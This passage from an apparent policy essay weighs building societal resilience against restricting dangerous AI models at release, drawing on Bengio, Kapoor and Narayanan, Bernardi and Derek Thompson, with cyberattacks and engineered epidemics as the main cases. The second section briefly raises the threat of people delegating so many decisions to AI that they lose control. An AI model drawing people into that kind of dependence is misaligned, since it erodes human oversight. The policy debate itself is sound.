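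Bengio and colleagues judge current resilience efforts uneven and largely untested. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not. The case for making resilience central therefore rests more on history than on trials. Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download these tools, and they came to be used mostly for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Glasswing's backlog is another reason for caution.

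### Harms that nobody can absorb

Some harms cannot be reversed. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but compensation cannot bring back people who died in an epidemic. Software maintainers can also send one repair to every computer, whereas a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Bernardi and colleagues, who argue for adaptation, accept that some damage could be permanent if society responds too slowly. They discuss the possibility that people hand so many important decisions to AI that they cannot regain control.

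For such harms, the argument for stopping a dangerous model at its source is strong. The writer Derek Thompson, to whom the Knight essay replies, adds that AI develops abilities its developers do not foresee. Nobody can prepare defences, such as vaccine stockpiles, against a threat they have not foreseen. Thompson thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

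Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions gain a few months at most. To keep the restrictions working, a government would have to control open models, then ordinary API access, and perhaps research itself. If it relied on those controls alone, their failure would do more damage. Kapoor and Narayanan see value in milder steps that give defenders time, such as testing before release.

Their reply is convincing for most cyberattacks, where a few months of repairs can remove much of the danger. It is less convincing for an engineered epidemic, where one successful attack could kill millions and defences take years to build. A few months' delay would still help, especially if governments used it to extend DNA screening. But screening would not make it safe to publish a model that could design dangerous sequences that DNA suppliers would not recognise.
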